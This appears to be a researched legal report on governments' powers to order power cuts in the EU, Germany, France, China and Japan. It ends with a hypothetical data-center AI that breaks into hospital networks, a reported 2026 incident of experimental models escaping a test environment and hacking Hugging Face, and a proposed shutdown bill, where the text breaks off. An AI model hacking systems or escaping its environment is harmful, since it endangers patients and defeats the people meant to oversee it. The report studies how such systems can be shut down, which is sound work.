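The European Union cannot order a company to cut off an electricity customer. EU law sets out when grid operators may disconnect customers to save the grid, and it requires governments to try voluntary measures before they ration. The power to ration comes from national law. Germany and France both have rationing laws for energy shortages. In the face of some other danger, officials there would have to rely mainly on general public safety powers.

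### EU rules for saving the grid

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196*, usually called the emergency and restoration code, binds grid operators and distribution utilities directly, without needing a national law. Each national grid operator had to write a system defence plan by December 2018. The plan lists the measures the operator will use in an emergency, who must carry them out, and which high-priority users get special terms for disconnection. The national regulator or another designated body approves the list of high-priority users, or the principles for choosing them, unless national law already defines them.

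The first measure is automatic load shedding by frequency relays, as in the United States. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 cycles a second, the code's annex requires each country to disconnect 5 percent of its load at 49 cycles and a total of 45 percent by 48. Batteries and other storage units that are charging must switch to generating or disconnect before load shedding begins, if there is time.

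These relays operated in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, but the Iberian grid still collapsed. That blackout began with voltage that was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to push voltage higher.

The grid operator can also order manual disconnection to deal with overloaded lines or low voltage. In a shortage, it can do so only after asking generators and neighboring grid operators for help and finding that their help is not enough. It tells each distribution utility how many megawatts to disconnect, and the utility must do so "without undue delay". Within 30 days, the operator must send the regulator a report explaining why it acted and what the effects were.

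A separate rule lets the operator disconnect a single "significant grid user" if frequency or power flows go outside safe limits. The user must stay disconnected until the operator gives further instructions. The category includes every customer connected to the transmission system, so the rule would probably cover the Ridge Road data center if it were in France, where the transmission network includes 63,000-volt lines. If it were in Germany, Ridge Road might fall outside the category, because distribution utilities run the 110,000-volt lines that a 60-megawatt site would normally use.

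The European Commission also gave anyone affected a right to complain to the national regulator, which normally has two months to decide. Operators recover their reasonable costs through network charges. The code does not provide compensation for customers who lose power.

### Rationing as a last resort

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2019) covers crises too large for grid operators' technical rules to handle. It defines an electricity crisis as a present or imminent situation in which there is a significant electricity shortage or customers cannot be supplied. The cause can be anything from a drought to a cyberattack.

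Each country names an authority to declare a crisis and write a plan for handling it. The plan must explain when manual load shedding will take place, which kinds of users national law protects from it, and why they need protection. The Commission reviews the plans, but its opinions are not binding.

Governments can use "non-market-based" measures, such as forced disconnection, only when market options have run out or are clearly not enough. A government should therefore let grid operators pay factories to reduce their demand before it disconnects anyone. The measures must also be "necessary, proportionate, non-discriminatory and temporary". The national authority has to justify them in a report within three months of the end of the crisis.

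A country that receives emergency electricity from a neighbor has to pay for it. The bill includes any compensation the neighbor owes its own customers for going without power.

#### The 2022 demand targets

After Russia cut gas supplies, the Council of the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1854 in October 2022, about three weeks after the Commission proposed it. The regulation set each country a voluntary target of cutting monthly electricity use by 10 percent compared with previous winters, and a binding target of cutting use during peak hours by an average of 5 percent from December 2022 to March 2023. Countries had to designate at least a tenth of the hours in that period, or about 290, as peak hours, but could choose fewer if they saved as much energy.

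A country that expected demand to average 60,000 megawatts in those hours had to reduce it to 57,000. The government could choose how to do this, and the regulation did not require it to disconnect anyone. The targets have since expired.

#### What the Union cannot order

The Commission cannot declare an electricity crisis, tell a national grid operator to shed load, or have a customer disconnected. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but a case would take far too long to help in a blackout. The EU treaties also leave national security to each country.

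A Commission review found that existing regulations had helped, but that the EU still needed emergency measures during the 2021–2023 energy crisis, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces growing energy threats despite security laws offering stability*. On December 2, 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 2019/941. The new regulation would let the Commission declare an alert or an emergency for a region or the whole EU, according to A1.ro's *Curentul electric ar putea fi limitat în locuințe în caz de criză* (2026). ABC Color's *Bruselas propone eliminar la obligación de llenar al 90 % las reservas* (2026) reports that it would also create an EU category of protected electricity customers, who would get priority supply during emergency disconnections.

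Euronews' *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis* (2026) reported that an earlier draft went further. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea puteri mai mari în cazul unei crize energetice* reported that the draft would have let the Commission set the percentage by which countries had to reduce their use. It is unclear whether the December proposal kept that power. Even under the draft, the Commission would have ordered governments to make the cuts and left them to decide who used less. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

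### Germany: the grid operators' duty

Germany has four transmission grid operators, each responsible for its own area. Their emergency powers are in section 13 of the Energy Industry Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über die Elektrizitäts- und Gasversorgung* (2005). When the system is in danger, an operator is both entitled and obliged to act, in this order:

1. It reroutes power by switching lines.
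2. It uses market measures, such as calling on reserves and on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand.
3. It brings in reserve power plants.
4. If none of this will work in time, it adjusts any generation, transmission or consumption in its area, or orders others to do so.

The fourth step includes disconnecting customers, which the operator can do without a government declaration. The danger must be to the grid itself, such as a local failure or a loss of control over frequency or voltage. German law does not appear to give hospitals a general right to stay connected, so they rely on their own generators.

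The Act suspends the contractual obligations that a fourth-step measure affects and excludes liability for purely financial losses. A German utility that cuts off a factory on the operator's instructions is therefore better protected than an American one obeying a 202(c) order. If the operator concludes that even these measures cannot keep vital services supplied, it must tell the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator.

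### Germany: the federal load distributor

At that point the German government can use the Energy Security Act of 1975, which grew out of the oil crisis. The act applies when the supply of energy for vital needs is disrupted or in immediate danger, and market measures cannot fix the problem in time or at a proportionate cost. The federal government must first issue an ordinance finding that these conditions are met. A 1982 ordinance on electricity can then be used.

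The Federal Network Agency becomes the federal load distributor, which handles problems that cross state lines, while state authorities deal with regional ones. A load distributor can tell power companies what to generate and whom to supply. It can also directly order customers to limit how much electricity they take and what they use it for, or exclude them from supply. If electricity were short, the agency could order Ridge Road directly, rather than through its utility, to stop drawing power.

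The state has to pay only in some cases. If an order amounts to expropriation, the owner is entitled to compensation. For losses short of expropriation, a business can get a hardship payment if the damage threatens its existence or if refusing payment would be similarly unfair. A data center that loses $50 million but remains profitable would probably get nothing for an ordinary restriction on its electricity use.

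The German government appears never to have activated the electricity ordinance. In 2022, it restricted electricity use under a separate provision of the Energy Security Act on saving energy before a crisis. From September 2022 to April 2023, the rules banned most illuminated advertising at night and the lighting of buildings purely for decoration. They resembled the American brownout of 1945 but did not make utilities responsible for disconnecting offenders.

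A second set of load-distribution rules is meant for war or a serious threat of it. The *Verordnung über die Sicherstellung der Elektrizitätsversorgung (EltLastV)* lets load distributors issue orders only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy a danger to the public electricity supply or reduce the effects of a disruption. They should respect existing contracts and the purpose of a company's own power plant where possible. If they impose a supply contract, they must set the usual price or, if there is none, a reasonable one. The *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Elektrizitätslastverteilungs-Verordnung (EltLastVwV)* lets state economic authorities issue guidelines on supplying particular customers or regions. The government can normally use these rules only after the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has declared a state of tension or defense or specifically approved their use.

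### France: the order of 1990

The legal basis for load shedding in France is a ministerial order of July 5, 1990, amended in 2005. The national grid operator, RTE, proposed keeping existing national law as the basis for some of its arrangements under the EU code, according to a decision by the energy regulator CRE, *Délibération N°2019-164* (2019).

*Délestage* (2011), by the local utility Vialis, explains that a distribution utility may restrict or suspend supply, at RTE's request or on its own initiative, when the electricity supply is at risk in one of the cases the order lists. Enedis, which runs most of the country's distribution network, can receive RTE's instruction by phone if the automatic system fails. Its regional control rooms then open breakers remotely and rotate the outages among feeders to keep each customer's interruption under two hours where possible.

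The order protects three main groups:

- hospitals, laboratories and other sites where an interruption would endanger lives
- signals and street lighting essential to public safety
- industrial sites that an interruption would damage, especially those important to national defense

The prefect, who represents the central government in each department, decides which sites qualify. Users on a supplementary list get lower priority. A data center could apply, but the cost of an interruption would not on its own put it in the first group.

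#### The winter of 2022–23

France expected to need these powers in the winter of 2022–23. Russia had cut gas supplies, and at the end of August 2022, 32 of the country's 56 nuclear reactors were out of service, many for corrosion checks or repairs. RTE's public warning system, EcoWatt, would turn red about three days before likely cuts. In November, the government told prefects to prepare for outages that would also affect schools, trains and phone networks.

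No customer would lose power for more than two hours. Cuts would happen only between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. or between 5:30 and 8:30 p.m., according to the supplier Engie's *TOUT COMPRENDRE SUR LE DELESTAGE EN GAZ* (2022). Officials estimated that about 40 percent of the population would be spared, largely because they shared feeders with priority sites. Britain's rota plan allows longer cuts and permits them at any hour.

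The government also reduced demand without cutting off anyone's power. From October 2022 to April 2023, Enedis used smart meters to stop many electric water heaters from running at midday, so they heated water at night instead. The measure covered about 4.3 million customers. The weather was mild, people used less electricity and reactors came back into service, so EcoWatt never turned red and RTE did not order the planned cuts.

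During a longer shortage, the energy code lets the government control and distribute energy resources by decree, a power that dates from 1974.

### Requisition in France

Article L. 2215-1 of the French local government code lets a prefect requisition goods, services and the people needed to provide them. The prefect can do this only when there is an urgent threat to public order, health or safety, whether actual or foreseeable, and the prefect's own resources are no longer enough to deal with it. The prefect can also order "any useful measure" until the threat has passed.

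In October 2022, prefects used this power to make some striking workers return to fuel depots so that gas stations could reopen. Administrative judges rejected the unions' urgent challenges within days. These requisitions kept a service going, but the power is worded broadly enough for a prefect to order a utility's staff to open a breaker. The state pays a requisitioned company the normal commercial price for its work. That would cover the utility's work in disconnecting Ridge Road, but it is unclear whether it would cover the data center's lost business.

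The defense code lets the Council of Ministers authorize requisitions by decree for larger threats to the protection of the population or to activities essential to the life of the nation. These powers do not require an energy shortage.

### The five questions in each country

| Question | Germany: grid operator | Germany: load distributor | France: load shedding | France: prefect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
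| Who gives the order? | A transmission grid operator | The Federal Network Agency or a state authority | RTE or the distribution utility | The prefect |
| On what facts? | The grid is in danger and other measures are not enough | The government has found vital energy supplies in danger or disrupted | Electricity supply is at risk | There is an urgent threat to public order, health or safety |
| Who must obey? | Generators, utilities and customers | Power companies and customers | Utilities, which disconnect customers | Anyone whose property or work is needed |
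| How long, and who reviews it? | Until the danger ends; regulator and courts | While the finding lasts; courts, but a challenge does not suspend the order | Until supply recovers; regulator and courts | Until the threat ends; a judge can rule on an urgent challenge within 48 hours |
| What follows from disobedience? | Action by the regulator | Fines | Action by the regulator | Up to six months in prison and a €10,000 fine |

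### Dangers that do not come from energy supply

The EU regulations, the German rationing laws and the French load-shedding order would not apply if electricity were plentiful and someone were using Ridge Road's computers to prepare the release of a deadly virus, as in the British example.

In France, the prefect's power fits best. The prefect could order Ridge Road to shut down its computers and generators and requisition the utility's staff to disconnect the site. A judge would ask whether the police could have dealt with the threat by ordinary means, such as entering the building and turning off the machines.

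The French energy minister may also be able to act under Article L. 143-4 of the energy code. It allows temporary safeguard measures, without compensation, in a serious energy crisis, when the grid is threatened, or when there is a "risk to the safety of persons". A court would probably read that last phrase as a rule about dangerous electrical installations, because the article is in a part of the code about energy shortages and its example is suspending a power plant's license. The phrase could cover a virus if read alone, but the prefect is the safer choice.

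In Germany, the main legal basis for ordering a shutdown is the police law of the state where the data center is located. Police and public safety authorities can take necessary measures against a concrete danger, which means harm that is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. Suspicion alone normally justifies only further investigation. The authorities would first order the data center's operator to stop. They could order the utility, which has done nothing wrong, to cut the power only if the danger were serious and immediate and they could not stop it in time by other means. The utility could then claim compensation.

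A German utility can also disconnect a low-voltage customer without warning to avert an immediate danger to people or valuable property, and the danger does not have to be electrical under the wording of the rule. The rule is broader than PG&E's rule on unsafe equipment, but it would not apply to Ridge Road's high-voltage connection. The utility would have to check whether its contract with the data center contained a similar clause.

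## Orders addressed to electricity users in China and Japan

Governments in China and Japan can order businesses directly to use less electricity, whereas the US rules on large users mostly work through utilities. Japan's 2011 order set a fixed limit under a statute and backed it with a fine. Chinese officials rank businesses in advance, and the grid company can disconnect those that ignore their limits. In June 2021, the Chinese province of Sichuan had power companies cut off cryptocurrency mines even though it had electricity to spare, a rare example of officials cutting power to computers because of what they were used for.

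### Orderly electricity use in China

"Orderly electricity use" is the official Chinese term for rationing by administrative order. National measures from 2011 governed it until October 2023, when the *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), or Load Management Measures, replaced them. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, revised the rules because household demand had grown, extreme weather had become more common, and wind and solar power had made supply less steady, according to its *《电力负荷管理办法（征求意见稿）》修订说明*.

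Officials can now ration electricity in fewer situations. The old measures allowed rationing in a shortage, a "sudden event" or a similar situation, a definition found in Fengdu County Government's *关于印发丰都县有序用电管理办法的通知* (2013). The 2023 measures allow it in a foreseeable shortage or a similar situation, and only after extra generation, market purchases, paid demand reductions and emergency transfers have failed to close the gap.

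The process works like this:

1. Each year the provincial electricity department and the grid company draft a plan, and the provincial government approves it.
2. City and county officials decide which businesses must cut their use and by how much.
3. The grid company tells those businesses, and everyone rehearses the plan before each summer and winter.
4. When a shortage approaches, the provincial department reports to the provincial government and activates the plan.
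5. The grid company works out each day's cuts and gives businesses at least a day's notice.

Officials should first limit electricity use by illegally built projects, industries the state wants to shrink or eliminate, companies that exceed legal limits on energy use, and decorative lighting. They should protect homes, hospitals, schools, banks, farms, waterworks, telecommunications and the government, as well as safety equipment at mines and chemical plants. A company's rank therefore depends partly on industrial policy, while under Britain's rationing plan it depends more on the harm an outage would do.

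The plan must cover at least 30 percent of the area's record demand, in six steps of 5 percent. For the winter of 2021–22, Shanghai expected demand of up to 34,500 megawatts, with at most 30,000 available, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2021年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案* (2021). Under the 2023 measures, that gap of 4,500 megawatts, or 13 percent of demand, would bring an orange warning, the second highest of four, and require roughly the first three steps. Shanghai's plan ruled out cutting off households under any circumstances.

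The 2023 measures set no fine for a business that exceeds its limit. Officials order the business to comply and, if necessary, the grid company reduces the business's load remotely. If the violation is serious and could endanger the grid, the company notifies the government and stops the supply. Grid companies are gradually extending remote control to every customer that takes power at 6,000 volts or more. Customers must keep safety equipment, such as mine ventilation, off the remote-control system so that a remote cut does not stop it. They must also run their emergency generators when dispatchers tell them to.

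### The shortages of 2021

Coal plants generated more than 60 percent of China's electricity in 2021, and they could charge at most 10 percent above a benchmark price. The price of coal roughly tripled between January and October, to nearly 2,000 yuan a ton on the futures market. Many plants lost money on every unit of electricity they sold, so they had little reason to buy more coal and generate more.

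Provinces also had targets for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output. In August the planning agency gave its most serious warning to nine provinces where energy intensity had risen, including the manufacturing centers of Guangdong and Jiangsu. To meet the targets, some local officials then told factories to cut back. By late September about 20 provinces were restricting electricity use, and some factories in Guangdong could run only two days a week.

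Factory owners could not easily tell whether an order was issued because of a power shortage or to meet an energy-saving target. The 2023 measures address this by forbidding officials to ration users indiscriminately in the name of such targets.

The worst cuts were in the three northeastern provinces, Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang. From September 23, homes there lost power without warning, and traffic lights went out in the city of Shenyang. Ventilation failed at a factory in Liaoyang, and 23 workers went to the hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The grid company said that orderly cuts to industry had not been enough, so it had opened breakers under a separate emergency list to protect the grid. This emergency disconnection is the Chinese equivalent of American load shedding, and the 2023 measures exempt it from the requirement to give a day's notice.

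Growth in industrial output slowed from 5.3 percent in August to 3.1 percent in September, and steel production was 21 percent lower than a year earlier. Rationing contributed, but so did a property slump that had reduced demand for building materials and separate government limits on steel production.

In October, the National Development and Reform Commission's *关于进一步深化燃煤发电上网电价市场化改革的通知* (2021) let coal plants charge up to 20 percent above the benchmark price and removed that limit for energy-intensive customers. This change and increased coal mining did more to end the shortage than further rationing could have.

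### Sichuan's factories in August 2022

The next summer, record heat reduced hydropower in the southwest while demand rose in the east (Xu and Wang, 2023, *A decision framework for orderly power utilization*). Sichuan normally gets about 80 percent of its electricity from dams.

On August 14, the provincial industry department and the grid company told industrial users in 19 of the province's 21 cities and prefectures to stop production from midnight. The order was due to last six days, but officials extended it to August 25. Factories could run only their safety equipment. Toyota and Foxconn stopped work at plants in the province.

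The order also covered companies that the normal plan protected. A good rank therefore protects a company only while the shortage is smaller than the plan allows for. If extreme weather or a disaster creates a larger gap, the 2023 measures now let the grid company extend the cuts without a day's notice, under an emergency plan that the provincial government has approved.

### Cutting off cryptocurrency mines

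Cryptocurrency mines are essentially data centers, with large numbers of specialized computers that verify transactions and earn new coins. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on mining to control financial risk. Some provinces had their own reasons. Inner Mongolia, for example, had already closed its mines to meet energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021).

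Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reported that miners expected better treatment in Sichuan because they used hydropower. In the rainy season, the province's dams could produce more electricity than users needed. The provincial government had set up special zones to attract heavy users and had approved dozens of mines there since 2020, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. The miners paid extra fees in return for a stable supply.

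In a notice sent on June 18, 2021, the province's energy bureau and its development and reform commission told state-owned generators and distributors to cut off 26 listed suspected mines by June 20. The companies and local governments also had to look for other mines, cut those off immediately and report their progress by June 25. Caixin reported that June 25 was also the deadline for the disconnections.

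Huang (2021), in *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*, reported that the power went off early that Sunday. Huang also reported that, according to the notice, officials would close the 26 sites if they confirmed that mining was taking place, which left them a day and a half to check. On the Friday, the energy bureau told Caixin that it had not yet verified whether the documents were genuine.

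#### The authority for the notice

Press accounts trace the notice to the State Council committee's statement, and none mentions a provision of electricity law. Article 29 of China's Electricity Law requires continuous supply when the system is working normally. It allows interruptions for repairs, lawful rationing and a customer's illegal use of electricity, among other reasons, but the company must notify customers first. There was no shortage to justify rationing. Mining was also not clearly illegal in June 2021, and the government had approved most of the listed sites. The legal basis was therefore weak, though a state-owned power company had little reason to refuse.

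The central government issued a clearer policy in September. Eleven agencies banned new virtual currency mining projects and called for tighter control of existing ones, to save energy and cut carbon emissions, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Their notice prohibited supplying electricity to mines. It also listed mining among the industries that China intends to eliminate, so any remaining mine would be among the first to lose power in an ordinary shortage. But the notice is a policy document, which ranks below a law or a formal regulation.

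#### What the miners did next

Caixin reported that one mining company said it would move to Kazakhstan and another chose Europe and North America. China's measured share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from nearly half in the spring of 2021 to about zero that summer, then returned to about 20 percent by January 2022. Some miners had probably kept operating and hidden their location. In late 2025 the mining company Luxor put the share at 14 percent, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025).

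The Sichuan notice worked best against mines that had registered with the government. Others bought power privately from small hydroelectric plants, so the state-owned companies could not disconnect them. Miners elsewhere disguised themselves as data research or storage businesses, according to Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021). Shanghai later made data center operators sign a pledge not to mine. Those that broke it faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

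In December 2025, reports spread that officials had cut power to about 400,000 mining machines in Xinjiang. Coinlive's *Mining machines in Xinjiang suddenly lost power* repeated a rumor that they had also forbidden the mines to use backup power. Some kind of shutdown probably happened, but its scale is doubtful. Much of the drop in Bitcoin's computing power that day came from groups of miners based mainly in North America, and TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) estimated the crackdown's effect at about a fifth of the figure first reported.

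### Japan's order of summer 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, disabled many power plants in eastern Japan, including the nuclear plant at Fukushima. TEPCO, the Tokyo utility, imposed rolling blackouts on ten weekdays that month. These disrupted homes and industry so badly that the government wanted another way to manage the shortage that summer.

The Japanese government expected demand of 60,000 megawatts in TEPCO's area and a supply of 53,800, so users had to cut at least 10.3 percent. The government set the target at 15 percent because of the risk of aftershocks and of breakdowns at old plants, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The target applied to everyone, including households. Companies were already making voluntary plans, and the government added a legal limit for large users to make the cuts reliable and fair.

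The limit came from Article 27 of the Electricity Business Act, which let the economy minister restrict electricity use when a shortage would otherwise harm the economy, daily life and the public interest. The economy ministry's *電気事業法に基づく使用制限の具体的内容について* (May 25, 2011) applied the restriction to each site with a contract for 500 kilowatts or more. Starting July 1, it was in force on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. in the areas served by TEPCO and Tohoku Electric.

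Each site had to keep its hourly demand below 85 percent of its peak from the previous summer. If the Ridge Road data center had been in Tokyo and had peaked at 60 megawatts, it could have drawn 51 megawatts. It could have made up the difference with its own generators, because the limit applied only to grid power.

Sites could also share a limit if they applied 14 days ahead, according to *電気事業法第27条による電力の使用制限の実施*, a document from Japan's land and infrastructure ministry. For example, if two factories had each peaked at 10 megawatts, one could carry on as normal if the other cut its demand to 7, because together they would use 17 megawatts, or 85 percent of their combined peak.

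Hospitals did not have to make any cut, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *使用最大電力（kW）の抑制について* (2012). Waterworks could apply to cut 5 percent instead of 15, and some data centers also qualified for smaller cuts. A deliberate violation carried a fine of up to 1 million yen, then about $12,500, according to Japan Today's *Power usage restrictions implemented for first time in 37 years*. That is very little for a large manufacturer, so the order must have depended mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. Carmakers, for example, closed on Thursdays and Fridays and worked at weekends, when the limit did not apply.

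*電力需給対策について* (相田, 2012), a presentation from the economy ministry's regional bureau, reports that peak demand fell by 18 percent in TEPCO's area and 15.8 percent in Tohoku's. Fairly cool weather also contributed to the drop, as did savings by households, which faced no fines. The government ended the restriction early, on September 2 in the disaster areas and September 9 in the rest of TEPCO's area, as *電気事業法第２７条に基づく電気の使用制限の緩和について* (2011) announced.

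Western Japan also had a shortage that summer. Kansai Electric's projected supply was 6.2 percent below demand, but the government arranged transfers from other utilities and only asked customers there to save power. It does not appear to have issued a compulsory order anywhere since 2011.

The power remains in the Act. It is in Article 34 of a 2015 version, according to Japanese Law Translation's *電気事業法* (1964). Later amendments appear to have moved it to Article 34-2, so an official drafting an order should check the current numbering. The minister can limit how much electricity people use, when they use it and for what purpose, but only as far as necessary to overcome a shortage. The power would not cover an order against dangerous computing if electricity were plentiful.

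### Speed, legal certainty and recourse

| | Orderly use in China | Sichuan's notice on mines | Japan's 2011 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Listed businesses | Power companies | Large users |
| Time to prepare | Normally at least a day | Less than two days | Five weeks |
| Legal basis | National measures based on electricity law | Policy against mining | An act of parliament |
| If a user refused | Remote cut or disconnection | The user had no choice | A fine |

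Japan's order gave users the most certainty. A factory manager could work out the limit from the previous summer's bills and plan shifts around it. But officials can give five weeks' notice only when they can predict the shortage, and a fine does not stop a company that is willing to pay it. In China, officials can reduce demand within a day without users' cooperation, because they have already chosen which businesses to cut and the grid company can control those businesses' load.

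A Chinese business that loses power can complain to the energy regulator about its supplier, under the State Electricity Regulatory Commission's *供电监管办法* (2009). A complaint is of little use if the supplier was following a government order. The business can also ask a higher authority to reconsider the order, or sue the agency that issued it. In such a case, a court can decline to rely on an unlawful policy document but cannot strike it down.

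The approved miners in Sichuan could also argue for compensation under China's Administrative Licensing Law, which requires it when the government withdraws a valid license because circumstances have changed. They would have had to show that their approvals counted as licenses, and none appears to have won compensation this way.

Private lawsuits also became harder to win. In one Beijing case, a company sued a data center operator for about 5.3 million yuan in lost Bitcoin mining income after repeated power failures. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the mining contract was void because it wasted energy and offended public order. China's highest court published the ruling in 2023 as a model for other judges.

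In Japan, a user could ask the ministry for a smaller cut before the order took effect. To fine a user for violating the order, the government had to prove in a criminal court that the violation was deliberate.

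## A test case: ordering power off at a data center for a reason unrelated to the grid

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, federal officials conclude that an AI system at Cedar Bend, a 300-megawatt data center, has broken into the networks of hospitals in several states and will disable more of them by night. An American company owns the building, the computers and the AI system. The company thinks the officials are wrong and refuses to turn the system off. The grid is operating normally, and nobody knows yet whether a person told the system to attack.

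Bay Electric, a private utility, supplies Cedar Bend over two high-voltage lines and could open the breakers on both within minutes. The site's diesel generators would then start and keep the computers running. Officials therefore need authority over the data center's operator as well as the utility.

### Federal energy powers

The Secretary of Energy could sign a 202(c) order the same day, relying on the phrase "other causes" in the section's list of emergencies. The company would reply that there is no shortage of electricity and that the section does not mention disconnection. Either argument would be enough to defeat the order, and the company would probably win on both.

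Section 215A does cover disconnection, once the President identifies a grid security emergency. The President's lawyers could argue that a system able to break into hospitals could also break into grid control rooms, which puts the grid in "imminent danger". That would be persuasive if someone had caught the system probing a control room. Without such evidence, the argument is too broad, because the existence of any skilled hacking group would then justify a permanent grid security emergency.

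The Defense Production Act restricts the rationing of electricity, so the government might instead place a priority order for all of Cedar Bend's computing capacity, for example to defend hospital networks. The company would have to fill that order before doing its own work, which would leave no computers for the AI system. Federal rules let the government demand an answer to some emergency orders within six hours. But the Act exists to obtain things the government needs, and if officials left 300 megawatts of computers idle, a court would probably see the purchase as a pretext. The government could also use this approach after December 11 only if Congress keeps the Act in force.

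### Foreign-threat powers and the export rules

If investigators traced the attack to a foreign group renting computers at Cedar Bend, the President could use IEEPA to prohibit the company from serving that group. The Act does not apply if everyone involved is American. It also excludes "informational materials", which is partly why a federal judge blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. An AI company could try the same defense, although it fits a chatbot's answers better than commands to break into a hospital's computers.

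In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted AI models without cutting off anyone's electricity. The department invoked an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their strong hacking abilities, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report of remarks by US Representative Ted Lieu. British MP Chi Onwurah described a decision "to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model" in a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

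Both accounts are secondhand, but they could describe the same restriction. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to close a model to everyone.

Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can quickly impose a license requirement by notifying a single company, and such decisions are hard to challenge because Congress has sharply limited court review of them. A company could still dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving the technology behind it.

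At Cedar Bend, an export order might cut off foreign users within hours. It would not stop the company from running the system itself, so the hospitals would be safer only if the attack came through a foreign user's account.

### The grid operator and the utility

The grid operator could have the breakers opened within the hour if it had a reason related to the grid. The power demand of AI computers can swing sharply, and repeated jumps of 100 megawatts might be such a reason. If demand is steady, the operator has no such reason, and any call from officials asking it to invent one would be recorded.

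Bay Electric's own right to disconnect depends on the state. A rule as broad as New York's would allow disconnection over an attack on hospitals, but some rules cover only unsafe wiring or equipment. Even if the rule allowed it, the utility might refuse. At $70 a megawatt-hour, it would lose about $500,000 a day in sales and risk a much larger lawsuit over evidence it is in no position to judge.

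### A judge, a governor or the President alone

A federal judge is the best choice on these facts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers and lets victims sue for an injunction, so the hospitals would have a legal claim. There is also precedent for a fast order against harmful software. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued the unknown people behind Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and a judge let the government send those computers a command to stop.

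A judge with sworn statements from the hospitals' security staff could sign a temporary restraining order by late afternoon. The order could require the company to stop the system and keep its generators off, and require Bay Electric to open the breakers. Agents could also ask a magistrate for a warrant to seize computers used in a crime, even if the owner is not a suspect. The warrant would have to specify what to seize, so it might not justify shutting down the whole site if the system used only one hall.

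The company's best defense is that the Act punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody intended this one. The government could reply that the company has known about the attack since 8 a.m. and has chosen to let it continue. That argument works only if the attack is under way. If officials only predicted an attack, they would have no completed crime to show the judge and would probably have to rely on public nuisance, which is harder to prove in advance.

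A governor with broad emergency powers could order both the company and the utility to act, and send state police to enforce the order. An attack on hospitals would justify such an order much better than a vague fear about software. But some of those hospitals would need to be in the state, and the governor might have to rely on federal evidence that the company is not allowed to see.

The President could act without a statute and cite the power to repel a sudden attack, but the government could not easily claim there was no time to find a judge.

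These are rough times for each route, assuming that nobody who receives an order resists it:

| Route | When the breakers open | If the company sues |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's tariff | 10 a.m. | Depends on the wording |
| Grid operator | Within an hour of a real grid problem | Unlawful without one |
| President alone | Noon | Probably unlawful |
| Section 215A | Early afternoon | Unlawful unless the grid is in danger |
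| Governor | Mid-afternoon | A fair chance of standing |
| Federal court order | 5 p.m. | Likely to stand if the evidence is good |
| Section 202(c) | Evening | Probably unlawful |
| IEEPA | Evening | Unlawful without a foreign threat and interest |
| Defense Production Act | Never, but the computers may be busy by evening | Doubtful |
| Export rules | Never, but foreign users may lose access by evening | Likely to stand |

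### Changing the facts

If the AI system were attacking the grid, the grid operator could order the site off at once to keep the grid stable, as long as disconnecting it would help. Section 215A could also apply, but it requires a "malicious act", which is easy to show if a person directed the attack. If nobody did, the government would have to argue that sabotage is malicious whoever or whatever carries it out, or that the company became responsible when it refused to stop the system. No court appears to have decided whether software alone can commit a malicious act.

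If the company agreed to stop, officials would not need legal authority over the electricity supply. The company could shut the system down itself and leave the rest of the site running. It might still ask for a written order to show to customers who sue over the interruption. If the company only rents space to the AI's developer, it can usually turn off the developer's power only on the grounds in the lease, so officials should ask to see the lease before relying on the company's consent.

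If Cedar Bend ran on its own gas turbines, Bay Electric might have no breaker to open. Turbines supplied by a pipeline can run for months, while diesel generators at a site this size need constant fuel deliveries. The gas supplier could close the valve, but the emergency powers over the electric grid do not apply to it. Officials would need a court order or a governor's order that named the data center company and, if necessary, the gas supplier.

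Now suppose the system runs on five 60-megawatt sites in five states. To cut the power, officials would need to deal with as many as five utilities, and each governor could act in only one state. A federal injunction against the company would cover all five sites. If the company ignored it, the government would still have to find the right breakers at each site, and other businesses in those buildings might lose power too.

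In Britain, a senior minister could probably make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act the same day, because disruption to health services counts as a threat to human welfare. The company's best argument would be that an ordinary police warrant would have been enough.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a powerful AI system.

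Three conditions would have to be met:

- Developing the system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
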